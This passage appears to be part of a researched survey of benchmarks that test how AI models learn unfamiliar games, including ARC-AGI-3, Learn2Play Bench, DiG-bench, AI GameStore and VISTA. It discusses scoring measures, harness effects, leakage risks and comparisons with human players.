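3. It runs the program over the log. If a prediction differs from what happened, the guess is wrong and the agent rewrites it.
4. Once the program reproduces the log, the agent searches inside it for a way to win. This uses no actions.
5. It plays the plan, and returns to step 2 if the game does something unexpected.

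EMPA, the theory-based learner for VGDL games, followed a similar cycle in 2021. Its designers gave it the language in which the games' rules were written, whereas these agents have only a general programming language.

Ryan Brown's Retrodict lets the agent act on a rule only after the rule reproduces the recorded history. It scored 99.9% on the public games for $654. Sergey Rodionov's baseline1 scored 99.0% for $400. Tycho, by Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, who also worked out the mechanics of ls20, can hand the program-writing to a second agent. It scored 100% for $2,986. All three entries date from 15 to 29 July, before GPT-6. Their developers measured the scores themselves, on games whose solutions anyone can look up.

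Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, compares Schema, a specialised harness from the same period, and another harness, WorldModeler, with the PRO-LONG method, which keeps the history in an outside log and retrieves only the relevant parts. PRO-LONG reached similar scores with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. Strands Agents markets the approach as the basis of its own product, but the result fits other evidence that much of the benefit comes from a searchable memory. The Strands Agents agent, which uses this method, wrote 734 scripts over the 25 public games.

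Memory and code tools did not help every system. In May the foundation adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with both, which scored 5.2% on the public games for $2,912. DreamTeam, which coordinates six agents, scored 38.1% the same month for $18,000. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that started with no hand-made tools, wrote its own skills and revised its own prompt during play. It scored 20.5% in June. The leaderboard does not list the model each entry used, so better models may explain some of the difference between May and July.

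### The offline competition

These harnesses mostly call commercial models, whose training data may include anything. The annual ARC Prize competition removes that uncertainty about leaks because entrants' systems play the hidden games offline, on one graphics processor and in at most nine hours.

Tufa Labs, a research company in Zurich, led at the end of June with The Duck, which uses Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, and plays by writing and running Python. The model can view the board as a picture, as a text grid, or one region at a time. When the conversation gets too long, the harness drops the oldest messages. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs found that its hand-built tools hurt the model's play, and it credited its gains to pictures and better base models. Similarly, the third-placed entry had its best run with nearly all its extra machinery switched off.

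*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes another offline system. The claim in its subtitle is in some tension with the foundation's finding that Opus 4.6 could read the grid, but a small model may well have trouble reading grids that a large one reads easily.

In the final results of 4 December, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came second. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

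*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of moves. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain when the model's working memory fills up. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto one graphics card, Frieder removed parts of it and stored the rest at very low precision. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the private one on which Tufa Labs won. Frieder attributes the score to many choices together rather than to any single component.

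### Learning on the spot, or practice beforehand

One argument for taking the adapter scores at face value is that the human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a harness that wipes a model's reasoning after each move gives it a handicap they did not have. The adapter adds no hints about the games, and any developer can use its settings. The technology site Noqta argues that switching on these settings is closer to correcting a mistake in running the model than to tuning for the test. It also says that no harness is neutral, because every choice about what to keep favours somebody.

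The foundation itself predicted in its April paper that the best ideas from harnesses would move into the models, as chain-of-thought prompting did when it became part of OpenAI's o1. Retained reasoning looks like another case, so it seems fair to count a model's memory as part of the model.

This reveals little about how much the models learned during the games. A company that wanted a high score could have trained its model on invented imitations of the test, as the foundation suspects happened with its first two tests. For ARC-AGI-3, it could have started from the 25 public games, their code and hundreds of recordings of human play. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not address whether GPT-6 had such practice. The compact notes are equally consistent with practice on similar games and with general skill at programming and mathematics.

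The semi-private games could also leak directly, because every official test sends them to the company whose model is playing. The companies agree not to keep them, and ARC Prize watches for leakage by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. This check stops working when a model gets nearly everything right on both sets. ARC Prize's April paper calls the public games materially easier than the semi-private ones, but its current testing policy calls them harder. Sol did better on the public games, scoring 13.3% against 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

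The offline competition is the best evidence that high scores do not require leaks, because its final games never go to an AI company. In it, a system built for this one benchmark scored 72.56% on a single graphics card, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the semi-private games with the standard harness. Frieder did not train on the test games, but one of the submissions switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning. If developers can prepare an open model this well for games they have never seen, a high score from a commercial model does not by itself show an ability that extends beyond such games.

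Marcus (2026), a sceptic, reached a similar position in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. A cognitive scientist, he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he welcomed Astra's notes as a vindication. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

The evidence suggests that the leading models work out the rules of individual games they have not seen before. Nobody has found them reciting solutions, and their notes and programs change as the game does. But it is unknown how much this skill depends on practice with similar games. Under Chollet's definition, such practice is part of a model's priors, so the scores cannot show that the models learn as efficiently as a person.

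### What the action count leaves out

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, it found that leading models tend either to misunderstand how a game works or to play about as efficiently as a person once they understand it.

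The count includes only game actions, so an agent with code tools may try thousands of moves in its own program before making one in the game. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

It also does not account for cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation's human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The foundation estimated that the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. The adapter made Astra cheaper to run, since the 62.7% run on the standard harness cost $26,098. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. All of these runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy.

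ARC Prize also lists as limits that the games are deterministic and have fixed mechanics and goals, unlike most problems outside a benchmark. Determinism suits the agents that write programs, because a single wrong prediction refutes a rule. In a game with chance events, they would have to decide whether the rule was wrong or the outcome was due to chance.

The foundation did not regard a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence, and it is preparing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for the first quarter of 2027. In September it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, an AI's ability to improve itself repeatedly. By December, according to Faisal, the organisers had settled on what they call the "invention gap", with tasks meant to require the player to come up with new ideas.

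## Learn2Play Bench and tests of improvement over repeated play

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player's first contact with a game, so it cannot measure whether the player would do better the next time. To measure that, researchers let a player repeat a game and record the score of each episode (one complete play). A learning curve plots these scores in order.

The last score on the curve leaves out where the player started. In this invented example, players A and B both score 80 in their fifth episode:

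```
Score (invented)
 80 |   B         B    B    AB
 60 |        B         A
 40 |        A    A
 20 |   A
  0 +--------------------------
        1    2    3    4    5
                Episode
```

A learned most of the game by playing it. B was nearly as good at the start as at the end, perhaps from knowing similar games. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, use four measures, and three of them separate the two players:

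| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Highest score | 80 | 80 |
| Mean | Average of all episodes | 48 | 76 |
| Learning gain | Average of the last two episodes minus the average of the first two | +40 | +10 |
| Learning slope | Points per episode, from a straight line fitted to the scores | +14 | +2 |

A's larger gain doesn't make it the better learner. B started with an average of 70, so if the highest possible score is 100, it could gain at most 30 points. Dividing each gain by the points available would partly correct for this (57% for A and 33% for B), but Li and colleagues report the plain difference.

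### Twenty games with unfamiliar rules

Learn2Play Bench, which a team at the National University of Singapore published in October 2026, consists of 20 text games. The player reads a description of the situation, picks from a list of allowed actions, and reads the result. The games involve no randomness, and each calculates a score at the end. The player knows the goal but has to discover the rules.

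Language models' training data includes a great deal about offices, inns and dungeons, so Li and colleagues invented rules that they believe no existing game uses, and made some of them contradict common sense. In *SynergyCorp*, an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion, and hard work does not. In *GemForge*, the player has to find out which ingredients combine into valuable gems. In *Poisoner*, the player serves dishes to a king and infers his tastes from what he refuses.

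Ten of the games are fixed, so every episode is identical and a player can reuse a map or a recipe. The other ten are re-shuffled, so their menus, characters or layouts change between episodes while the rules stay the same.

Players get five episodes of each normal game and ten of each of the five hardest games, and those five games count three times as much in the averages. Each model plays three trials of every game and carries nothing over from one trial to the next. To put the games on one scale, Li and colleagues divide each score by a reference score and multiply by 100. The reference for *GemForge* is 791, so a raw score of 426 becomes 54. The reference is exact for 14 games, but for the other six it is a partial result or an estimate, so 100 may not be the true maximum.

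### Scores that depend on what the software remembers

Li and colleagues ran eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that lets a model run commands and keep files. They also ran two of the models in their makers' own coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The table shows a selection of the results, with human results for comparison.

| Player | Gain | Slope | Max | Mean |
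|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | +23.0 | +5.22 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | +23.8 | +5.88 | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | +25.2 | +6.30 | 72.5 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | +21.3 | +5.13 | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | +27.1 | +6.59 | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | +14.5 | +3.71 | 57.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | +22.2 | +5.66 | 74.3 | 54.8 |
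| Best person on each game | +21.6 | +7.33 | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Average person | +10.4 | +2.72 | 43.6 | 31.2 |

In OpenCode, Opus 5.5 had the highest scores and Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. Qwen started lower, and its slope exceeded GPT-6 Astra's by less than the usual variation between trials.

None of these models changed its weights during the test, so whatever a model learned in one episode reached the next only as text that the harness kept. When Li and colleagues gave Opus 5 a harness that erased everything between episodes, its gain was −5.1, so repetition alone did not help it. With Claude Code, the same model gained 27.1. Such a learning curve therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and it is risky to conclude that one model learns faster than another when their harnesses differ.

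Good notes preserve the evidence as well as the conclusion. One harness rewrote Opus 5's instructions after each episode. In *GemForge*, the model combined jade with opal and got worthless slag, and the rewritten instructions then ruled out combining any gems of that level or the next, including combinations it had not tried. Its scores were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83, about a tenth of the reference. Kimi K3 did better on all four measures when a harness gave it the complete record of earlier episodes than with any of five alternatives, most of which summarised the record. But Opus 5 did better on every measure with at least one of the summarising methods than with the complete record.

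A high score also doesn't prove that a player has found the rules. In *SynergyCorp*, stealing a lunch and then using buzzwords earns a bonus, but only in that order. Li and colleagues searched the logs of eleven combinations of model and harness and found no complete evidence that any of them had established this rule. Yet Opus 5 in Claude Code had best scores averaging 90 on that game.

### The same rules in a new setting

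A player can improve at a fixed game by remembering what worked, without knowing why it worked. To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues made a control version of each re-shuffled game that repeated the same instance ten times, and compared the learning slopes of the two versions.

| Model in OpenCode | Same instance each time | New instance each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
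| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the instances stayed the same, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when they changed. This suggests that much of its improvement came from remembering particular answers. The drops for Kimi K3 and Opus 5, and Qwen's small rise, could be due to chance, since there were only three trials.

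In the tenth episode of *SynergyCorp*, three models met the same new bosses with 30 actions available. Opus 5 had learned in earlier episodes that the objects on a boss's desk indicate which actions that boss likes. It often chose a good action immediately and scored 137, equal to the reference score. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

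By contrast, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its five *Poisoner* episodes, although the menu kept changing and the king had both accepted and refused dishes from that position.

### Which people the models are compared with

Between 21 and 30 paid college students played each game without AI tools or code, with a bonus for the highest scores. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peak scores than any agent. That comparison favours people, because the "best person" is a different student on each game, whoever scored highest, while each model's figure is an average over three trials. The average student scored 43.6, below every model in OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini.

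A high first score also limits how much improvement a test can measure. In the human records, the best player of *PrimordialSoup*, a game about chemical recipes, scored 100 in the first episode and so could not improve.

How people played may be more informative than their ranking. On the fixed games, the three best people changed their sequence of actions more from one episode to the next than Opus 5 did with its various memory methods. After a drop in score, these players set a new personal best in the next episode in 13 of 39 cases, compared with 52 of 238 for the model. These are small numbers from selected players, but they are consistent with the logs, in which models repeat a strategy once it partly works. In one *GemForge* trial, Opus 5 concluded after some failures that higher-value gems were impossible and kept to a plan that scored 54 on the common scale.

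People did worse in games that required patient calculation. In *Model Auditor*, players probe a hidden system and predict its outputs. Opus 5 wrote programs to fit the rules, while the two best human players had almost stopped testing by the fourth episode.

### Practice at an obscure board game

A model can also score well on a measure of improvement by starting poorly. Schaul and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem with a separate learning phase. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* addresses it by running the test in two ways. Models play the opening part of a little-known wilderness card game, which has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. In the main run, a model plays ten times, and its result is the better score from the last two plays. In a separate run, it plays only twice and is told to score as high as possible from the start. The difference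 between the two results estimates how much the eight practice plays improved the score.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), which launched Learn2Play Bench, reported that models barely improved over as many as 30 plays. Newer models scored higher than older ones only because they started higher. The models also tried few of the possible card decks, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score.

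By October, Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models were gaining two or three. GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply because it exploited a card that let it avoid most of the game's difficulties, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not the discovery of one trick.

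An outside audit concluded that a model could plausibly learn in this test only through its notes and automatic summaries, and found that agents left contradictions in their notes uncorrected. Epoch AI agreed but chose not to make models tidy their notes, because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it is testing.

### Learning that doesn't change who wins

Players sometimes choose better moves long before they win more games. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, looked for such changes in three games where the obvious move is often a poor one:

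| Game | Obvious move | What stronger players consider |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Extend or block the most visible line | Threats several moves ahead, control of the centre |
| Othello on a 6 × 6 board | Flip the most discs now | Which moves each side will have later |
| CircleCat, in which the player walls in a cat | Put a wall next to the cat | Which exits the whole board leaves open |

For each position, a computer program rates every legal move, and a formula turns the ratings into shares that add up to 1, so that better moves have larger shares. The researchers then calculate

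$$\text{greedy value difference} = \text{average of } \left[P(\text{move played}) - P(\text{obvious move})\right]$$

If the player's move has a share of 0.5 and the obvious move 0.2, the turn contributes +0.3. A companion measure counts how often the player chose a better move when the obvious one was clearly bad.

Thirty-two people, mostly graduate students with no recent experience of the game they were given, played 709 games in all. The median player improved on these measures within about ten games. Players also improved on more specific measures between their first three games and their last three. All 12 Four in a Row players made choices closer to the computer's and used the centre more, and all nine CircleCat players got better at lengthening the cat's escape route. Some results were weaker. For example, 7 of 11 Othello players kept more moves open, which could easily happen by chance.

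Four language agents designed to learn from experience improved only at times and then got worse again. One lost a game of CircleCat when the cat escaped through a cell at the top edge. The agent's strategy notes already included advice on sealing shared exits, and they grew by about a tenth after the loss, but in the next game the cat escaped through the same cell.

Counting wins would have hidden most of this. In Othello the median person won none of the early or late games, and three of the four agents won no games in the periods compared. The study tests how players learn to use strategy in games with known rules, not how they discover rules. Most people have come across Four in a Row, and "no recent experience" doesn't rule out childhood games, so some of the human improvement may come from remembering.

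### Seventy private text games

*DiG-bench*, a collection of 70 games by Battleday and colleagues, tests discovery within a single play. Each game has up to 16 levels, which gradually reveal its rules. Lives and steps are limited, so a player needs informative experiments, as *Schema* (2026) points out in describing an agent tested on the public games. Many games have a "creative mode", a separate area where players can experiment without using up the level's steps.

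In one game the player learns to build a bridge by activating the letter `n`, then reaches a barrier three characters wide that the bridge cannot span. In creative mode the player can discover that standing on the symbol `~` makes the bridge three times as long. By then the level may be impossible to finish, in which case the player has to let the steps run out, restart the level and carry the `~` to the barrier.

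The researchers keep 49 of the 70 games private. Claude Opus 5 won 50 games, the most of any model they ran on the full set, and the small model Qwen 3.6 27B won one. Between them, the models won 57 different games, but only 9 of the 20 hardest. The researchers finished the runs in August 2026, before GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 came out.

General-purpose agent software did not help on the hardest games, unlike in Learn2Play Bench. One agent that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness. This is probably because most plays are short enough for the model to keep the whole history in context, so extra memory adds little.

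People found many of the games hard too, and some plays lasted over an hour. In *Import AI 469*, Clark guessed that models would reach human parity by the middle of 2027, comparing them with people who "were able to get 100%". Every game was beaten by at least one person, but no individual is known to have beaten them all. Battleday and colleagues used the human plays only to confirm that the games could be beaten, so there is no typical human score for models to match.

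### What text does to cultural knowledge

Text games let language models play without interpreting images, but every word carries cultural knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 bans letters for this reason. Battleday and colleagues mostly use short strings of symbols, but in one of their games lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another the meaning of each word is a clue to how brackets act on it. A player who couldn't read English would struggle with the second game, however good they were at learning.

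Li and colleagues take the opposite approach, filling their games with bosses, kings and haunted rooms and then breaking the expectations these words raise. A model then cannot succeed on common sense alone, but prior knowledge still matters. Someone who expects an office to reward hard work starts with a wrong guess, while someone who recognises office satire may try stealing the lunch early. A pretrained model can also learn from other tests to try strange options. Replacing the words with nonsense syllables, as *HERO'S JOURNEY* did with its text games, would show how much the original words help or mislead each kind of player.

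## Testing on the whole range of games people play

ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench use invented games in which ordinary knowledge is of little use. Other researchers prefer to keep human culture in the games and choose them from so wide a range that nobody can usefully prepare for particular titles. A player may then use anything it knows, as a person does with a new game, and the test shows whether that knowledge is enough.

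### An unannounced suite of games

Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI*, proposed testing AI on many video games instead of using the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. They objected that chatbots did well in Turing tests by using prepared conversational tricks. The tests also needed human judges, so a program could not practise on them thousands of times, and most programs fell so far short that the results did not show progress.

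In the proposed contest, the organisers pick a varied, unannounced set from the huge library of existing video games. The program gets the same picture and sound as a human player and acts through simulated versions of the same controls. It receives neither the rules nor a simulator, whereas the earlier general game-playing contests supplied at least one of these. The organisers may also slow its reactions to human speed.

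The program's score is its average rank over all the games, and it reaches human level if that rank is better than the average ranks of half the people who played them. Ranks avoid a problem with Atari percentages, where an extreme result in one game could dominate the average. But average ranks can hide failures. Suppose nine people and a program play ten games, and the program comes first in six and last in four. Its average rank is 4.6 and the people's is 5.6, so it would probably pass despite coming last in four games.

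Lehman and Miikkulainen wanted the range to include text adventures, which require language, and trivia games, which require facts. They suggested starting with games for young children and letting learning programs see the score, because a test that every program fails completely doesn't help anyone improve the programs. They were cautious about simplifying the test too much because researchers had once expected human-level chess to require human-level AI, but fast search turned out to be enough.

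The proposal predates large language models. An unannounced suite stops developers from tuning a program to the chosen games, but a pretrained model's training data may include guides to many of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey of researchers, included a similar milestone in which a system plays a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of game time. The system may train on other games beforehand.

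### AI GameStore

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the idea more precise. They define a human game as one that people designed for people to play, and they call the space of all such games, including those nobody has made yet, the "Multiverse of Human Games". They weight each game by how likely people are to create it and pass it on. Schaul and colleagues (2011) weighted games by the length of their descriptions, but Ying and colleagues object that this gives most of the weight to games that nobody would enjoy.

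They could not simply use existing games. Copyright prevents researchers from sharing them, they run on different systems, and recordings of people playing them are private. Many also move too fast for a model that needs seconds to reply, and models may have trained on them. So the researchers rebuilt popular games in a standard form:

1. They collected the top 100 titles in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, and 500 independent games from Steam, the largest online shop for PC games.
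2. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which of these a person could play within a few minutes, score with a number and understand without much specialised knowledge. Poker, for example, fails the last condition.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from its description, and a program tested it for bugs.
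5. A person played the result and told the model what to fix, in about five rounds on average.

The first collection has 100 games, each of which took about half an hour. Anyone testing them can also ask for a variant with new rules.

The third step removes much of the culture that the approach was meant to keep. A game that people can play in a few minutes has little room for a plot, so this step excludes games like *Pokémon*. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the collection covers only a small region of the space of games, mostly casual ones.

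The rebuilt games are still close copies of the originals. In a separate study, people compared clips of the new and original versions and rated the similarity of their rules at 86 out of 100, against 17 for unrelated games. A person or model that knows the original therefore starts with an advantage.

### Two minutes a game

The 106 human players, recruited online, had a mean age of 39. Each played ten games once, for two minutes per game. Seven models got the same amount of game time. The game paused every second while the model chose its actions for each fifth of the next second. The model's prompt contained a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and a scratchpad that the model could rewrite.

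Ying and colleagues expressed each result as a percentage of the median human score on that game, and limited it to between 1 and 10,000:

$$\text{normalised score} = \text{clip}\left(100 \times \frac{\text{model's score}}{\text{median human score}},\ 1,\ 10{,}000\right)$$

They then took the geometric mean of the 100 game scores, which is the hundredth root of their product. This keeps a few huge scores from dominating, but very low scores pull the result down sharply. Suppose a model reaches 20% of the human median on 65 games and scores zero on the other 35. The lower limit raises each zero to 1%, which gives a geometric mean of about 7%, compared with an ordinary average of 13%. With a lower limit of 0.1%, the geometric mean would be about 3%.

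The best model scored 8.5%, and the differences among the top six, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were not statistically significant. On 30–40% of the games, models scored below 1% of the human median. On most of the rest they scored 10–30%, and on a few easy ones they beat the median player.

Three raters had scored every game on how much it required each of seven abilities, such as planning, memory and physical reasoning. Models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves, and came close to people only on games that relied heavily on a single ability. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. None of the seven abilities is cultural knowledge, so the ratings don't measure how much the players relied on it.

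### VISTA

Eight months later, a newer model with better software beat the human median on some of these games. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a harness that stores every picture the game produces and lets the model look at any of them again. Most systems encode a picture once, when it arrives, and may later drop it or replace it with a written summary. But it isn't always clear at that moment which details the model will need.

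With VISTA, the model sees the current screen and can enlarge any part of it, call up earlier frames, or read the exact colours of chosen pixels. It keeps one file of notes on how the game works and another on the current situation. When its context is nearly full, the model writes a short summary and continues in a new context, with the notes and all the frames still available.

Han and colleagues first tested VISTA on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, adding its parts to GPT-5.6 Sol one at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

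| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, screen as a grid of text | 13.3 |
| Screen as a picture | 47.3 |
| Higher limits on moves and time | 51.7 |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when full | 65.8 |
| Two files of notes | 70.1 |
| Stored pictures that the model can inspect | 94.1 |
| Exact pixel colours | 99.0 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 100 with the complete harness and used 7,302 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. These games are public, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on unseen games, but the differences between rows are informative because every row uses the same model.

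Pictures may help partly because they are compact. A screen takes about 4,000 tokens (the units in which models process text) as a text grid and about 300 as a picture, so more of the game fits in the model's memory. When Han and colleagues used text grids in the complete harness, the score hardly fell.

Unlike several of the best ARC-AGI-3 agents, VISTA doesn't have the model write the game's rules as a program. Han and colleagues point out that writing such programs may become much harder as games become visually complex, so VISTA could matter more for commercial games than for coloured grids.

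They then used the same harness on ten AI GameStore games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above the human median, and far above its own score with a minimal harness. It also beat a baseline of human novices on 34 browser games from GameWorld, another collection.

The comparison with the 8.5% from February is loose because both the model and the harness changed. The ten games are presumably the ones Ying and colleagues released, along with recordings of people playing them, since the other 90 are private. In their tests, models did about equally well on the public games and on the whole set, but that was before anyone could study the public ones.

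### The top 100 games

Togelius and colleagues proposed a harder test in a 2026 paper. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, an agent should be able to beat each of the 100 most popular games on Steam or in Apple's App Store in about the time a person would need, with no earlier training on them. They called this a challenge that "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". A skilled player might need tens of hours, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*.

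They gave different reasons for each kind of system:

- Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a person does and produces specialists. Shifting the colours or positions on the screen can be enough to make a trained program fail.
- Planning programs of the kind that play chess and Go need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide.
- Language models learn mostly from text, not from sequences of moves and their results, and have no good way to build up knowledge over a long game. Their successes on famous games relied on software written for those games.

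They also argued that good games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". For example, a player of *Red Dead Redemption*, an open-world western, has to understand what it means to succeed as a morally troubled outlaw, and no score defines that success.

Popular Science illustrates the gap in learning speed by saying that a program takes 37 hours to work out a new game and a person takes under 10. The 37 hours match the 4 million actions that Dubey and colleagues' program needed for the robot-and-princess game, a tiny game that people finished in under a minute. The 10-hour figure is for full-length games, so the comparison greatly understates the gap between that program and people. It also has little bearing on the pretrained models that now play best.

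### How the reasons have held up

The paper's claims about reinforcement learning and planning still look sound for learners that start without prior knowledge, but its claims about language models quickly became outdated. The paper, as quoted in Popular Science, describes the result of giving a language model an unseen game as "almost certain failure". Before the end of the year, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games using its maker's memory features.

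The objection about game-specific software has also weakened. Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, and VISTA's tools work on any game that produces a picture. In the VISTA experiments, changing only the harness raised one model's score from 13 to 99, whereas NYU Tandon reports that general game playing would probably require entirely new architectures.

The point about building up knowledge has held up better, because the models that improved with practice at Epoch AI's board game did so only through notes and summaries.

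These results fall short of passing the top-100 test because the long games that models have finished are famous, and the unfamiliar games they have learned are short. The test requires games that are both long and unfamiliar, like the fan-made *Team Rocket Edition*, in which Fable 5 progressed much more slowly than in *FireRed*.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is the agent that looks most like a general player of commercial games. It uses Gemini to reason and can play 3D games it did not train on. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it playing titles such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim* by viewing the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. But the company describes giving its agents "ever more complex tasks", and completing tasks within a game is a lesser achievement than finishing the game in the time a person needs.

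A single commercial game can serve as a small version of the test. The blogger vjeux offered $10,000 for an AI that beats the game *Gambonanza* on its own, without prior knowledge. He had won in about two hours on his first, casual try. A prize for one game costs little to run, but it lacks the protection of wide sampling. Once the game is named publicly, a developer can study it and build what they learn into the harness, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether the system had prior knowledge.

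### Keeping culture in, or taking it out

Supporters of testing AI on human games argue that people have already selected games that exercise important abilities. Ying and colleagues see games as a curriculum that cultures have developed to prepare people for life, in which strategy games teach planning and role-playing games teach social judgement. On this view, a broad sample of popular games covers abilities that no test designer would think to list.

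The case for testing AI on the whole range of games people play is weaker for the games that researchers can test. Popular games have to be fun and easy to pick up, and some are popular because they are habit-forming. A collection of two-minute phone games leaves out most of the social judgement and long-term planning that make the full range an attractive test.

Games full of human culture also favour people who play a lot and models trained on that culture. Defenders of such tests can answer that common sense is part of the intelligence they want to measure, and that removing it would handicap people, who can't set it aside. Players' advantages on particular titles should tend to cancel out over a wide enough sample.

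Testing on a wide sample of games makes it pointless to prepare for one title, but it still rewards preparing for all of them. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of commercial games and the model then does well on a hundred others. That is enough for someone who wants an agent that can play anything, but it shows very little about how efficiently the model learns, because the skill came from extensive practice. Chollet warned that practice can produce skill in this way.

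Culture-free games come closer to isolating learning, since ARC-AGI-3's design rules leave a player few symbols to recognise and no walkthrough to remember. But still and fully predictable grids resemble few situations outside a laboratory, so success on them may predict little else. Samothrakis and colleagues make a similar complaint about games in general, which programs have beaten one after another without coming near general intelligence. They propose changing the rules without warning, which would make a game harder to prepare for without making it more like life outside games.

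The other side can reply that a narrow test may still expose a real weakness. In spring 2026 the leading models were writing much of the world's new software, yet they scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Kamradt told Push to Talk that the models had been trained very heavily for coding and did much worse outside it. Togelius and colleagues similarly described programming as a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback, that AI had mastered through extensive training. A test that resembled the models' everyday work would probably have missed this weakness.

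Han and colleagues found that one harness helped the same model on both kinds of test, which hints that the tests have something in common. But this evidence comes from one model, and the gains may only mean that both kinds of game require a good memory for pictures. A stronger check would be to run a dozen models on both kinds of test under the same conditions and see whether they rank in the same order.

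Researchers could also measure how much cultural knowledge helps players in human games. AI GameStore's variants keep a game's look but change its rules. If a model did much worse on a variant than on the original, and people did not, the model was probably relying on its memory of the original. Researchers could replace the pictures with plain blocks, as Dubey and colleagues did, to measure how much recognising the pictures helps a player.

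### Licences, speed and cheating

Testing on real games requires permission from the companies that own them. Google DeepMind has partnered with game studios and is building a collection of games for research, but outsiders can't easily repeat tests on games that only one company may use. Rebuilding games avoids that problem but may create a legal one, because a copy that looks more like the original is a better substitute but is also more likely to infringe it.

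Most models are too slow to play in real time. The seven in the AI GameStore study took 12 to 18 times as long as the human players, often more than 20 minutes for two minutes of play. Pausing the game makes the test possible but gives the model thinking time that a person doesn't have. Nobody can pause an online match against other people, so testing on a top-100 list that includes such games requires either faster models or a different rule for those games.

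Comparing AI with human players would also take a lot of human time. AI GameStore's main experiment used about 35 hours of human play, but if ten people played each of the top 100 games for 20 hours, the total would be 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The result would also depend on which players the researchers hired, since an experienced player may need far less time than a newcomer.

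Wide sampling protects against cheating only while the games are unfamiliar. A suite is unannounced only the first time it is used, so each new test needs new games. These are plentiful. Walker (2026), in *2026 Has Already Seen More Games Added To Steam*, put the number of new titles expected on Steam in 2026 at about 24,000, or some 65 a day. But GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* attributes 60–90% of the growth in monthly releases to games that use AI, almost none of which make money. Many of these are barely games designed by people for people.

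Filtering for popular games removes most of the poor ones, but by the time a game has 10,000 reviews, players have usually published guides and videos that the next generation of models may train on. Testers who want games that are both good and unfamiliar to the model have to use good games soon after release or modify popular ones.

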